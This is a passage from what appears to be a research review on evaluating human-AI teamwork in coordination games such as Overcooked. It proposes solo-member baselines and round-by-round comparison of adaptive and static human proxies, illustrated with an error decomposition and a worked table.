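Moghaddam and Alipour propose that future benchmarks use repeated episodes with the same partners and compare the team, in each episode, with the better of its two members working alone. In Overcooked, this baseline would help reveal when one player is idle or only compensating for the other. If an agent scores 100 alone and the team also scores 100, the team gains nothing from having a second player. The person may be contributing nothing, or may be doing useful work that only makes up for the agent getting in the way. They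 also want researchers to track how far people rely on the AI over time, and whether that reliance is justified, instead of measuring it once at the end.

### Testing a proxy round by round

None of these five studies with people compares an adaptive proxy's scores with people's in each round. The NestRL user study provides the human data for such a comparison, because it recorded how people's success changed over five rounds. To get the proxy data, researchers would have the same agents play the same series of rounds with an adaptive proxy.

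The average squared gap over $K$ rounds separates two kinds of error:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} G_k^2 = \bar G^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(G_k - \bar G\big)^2,$$

where $\bar G$ is the level gap. The first term on the right measures the error in level, and the second measures the error in the shape of the curve. If the agent doesn't change either, a static proxy has the same expected score in every round. Researchers can adjust it until the first term is zero, but the second remains as long as people's scores change.

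The table applies this to the agent that always circles clockwise. The slow learner is an adaptive proxy that switches direction with probability 0.2 after a mismatch, compared with 0.5 for people. The last column is the square root of the average squared gap.

| Partner | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 | – |
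| Static proxy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Static proxy, adjusted to people's average | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Adaptive proxy, slow learner | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The slow learner is much better than the original static proxy but barely better than the adjusted one. An adaptive proxy has to learn at roughly the right speed to offer much advantage, and a single average from real games can help almost as much as the wrong learning rule.

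A fair test would also include agents that were not used to build the proxy. If researchers choose the switching probability to fit people's scores with the clockwise agent, the proxy will reproduce those scores even if it predicts scores with other agents poorly. It should also pass the harder test of predicting how people's scores change with an agent that gives way or one that changes its behavior halfway through, and how far the score drops when a practiced person is paired with a new agent.

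Some of the necessary data may already exist. The action-disentanglement study recorded 24 people for about 20 minutes with each of two agents. If those recordings include repeated rounds in the same kitchen, the researchers could plot people's scores by round and compare them with static and adaptive proxies without recruiting anyone new.
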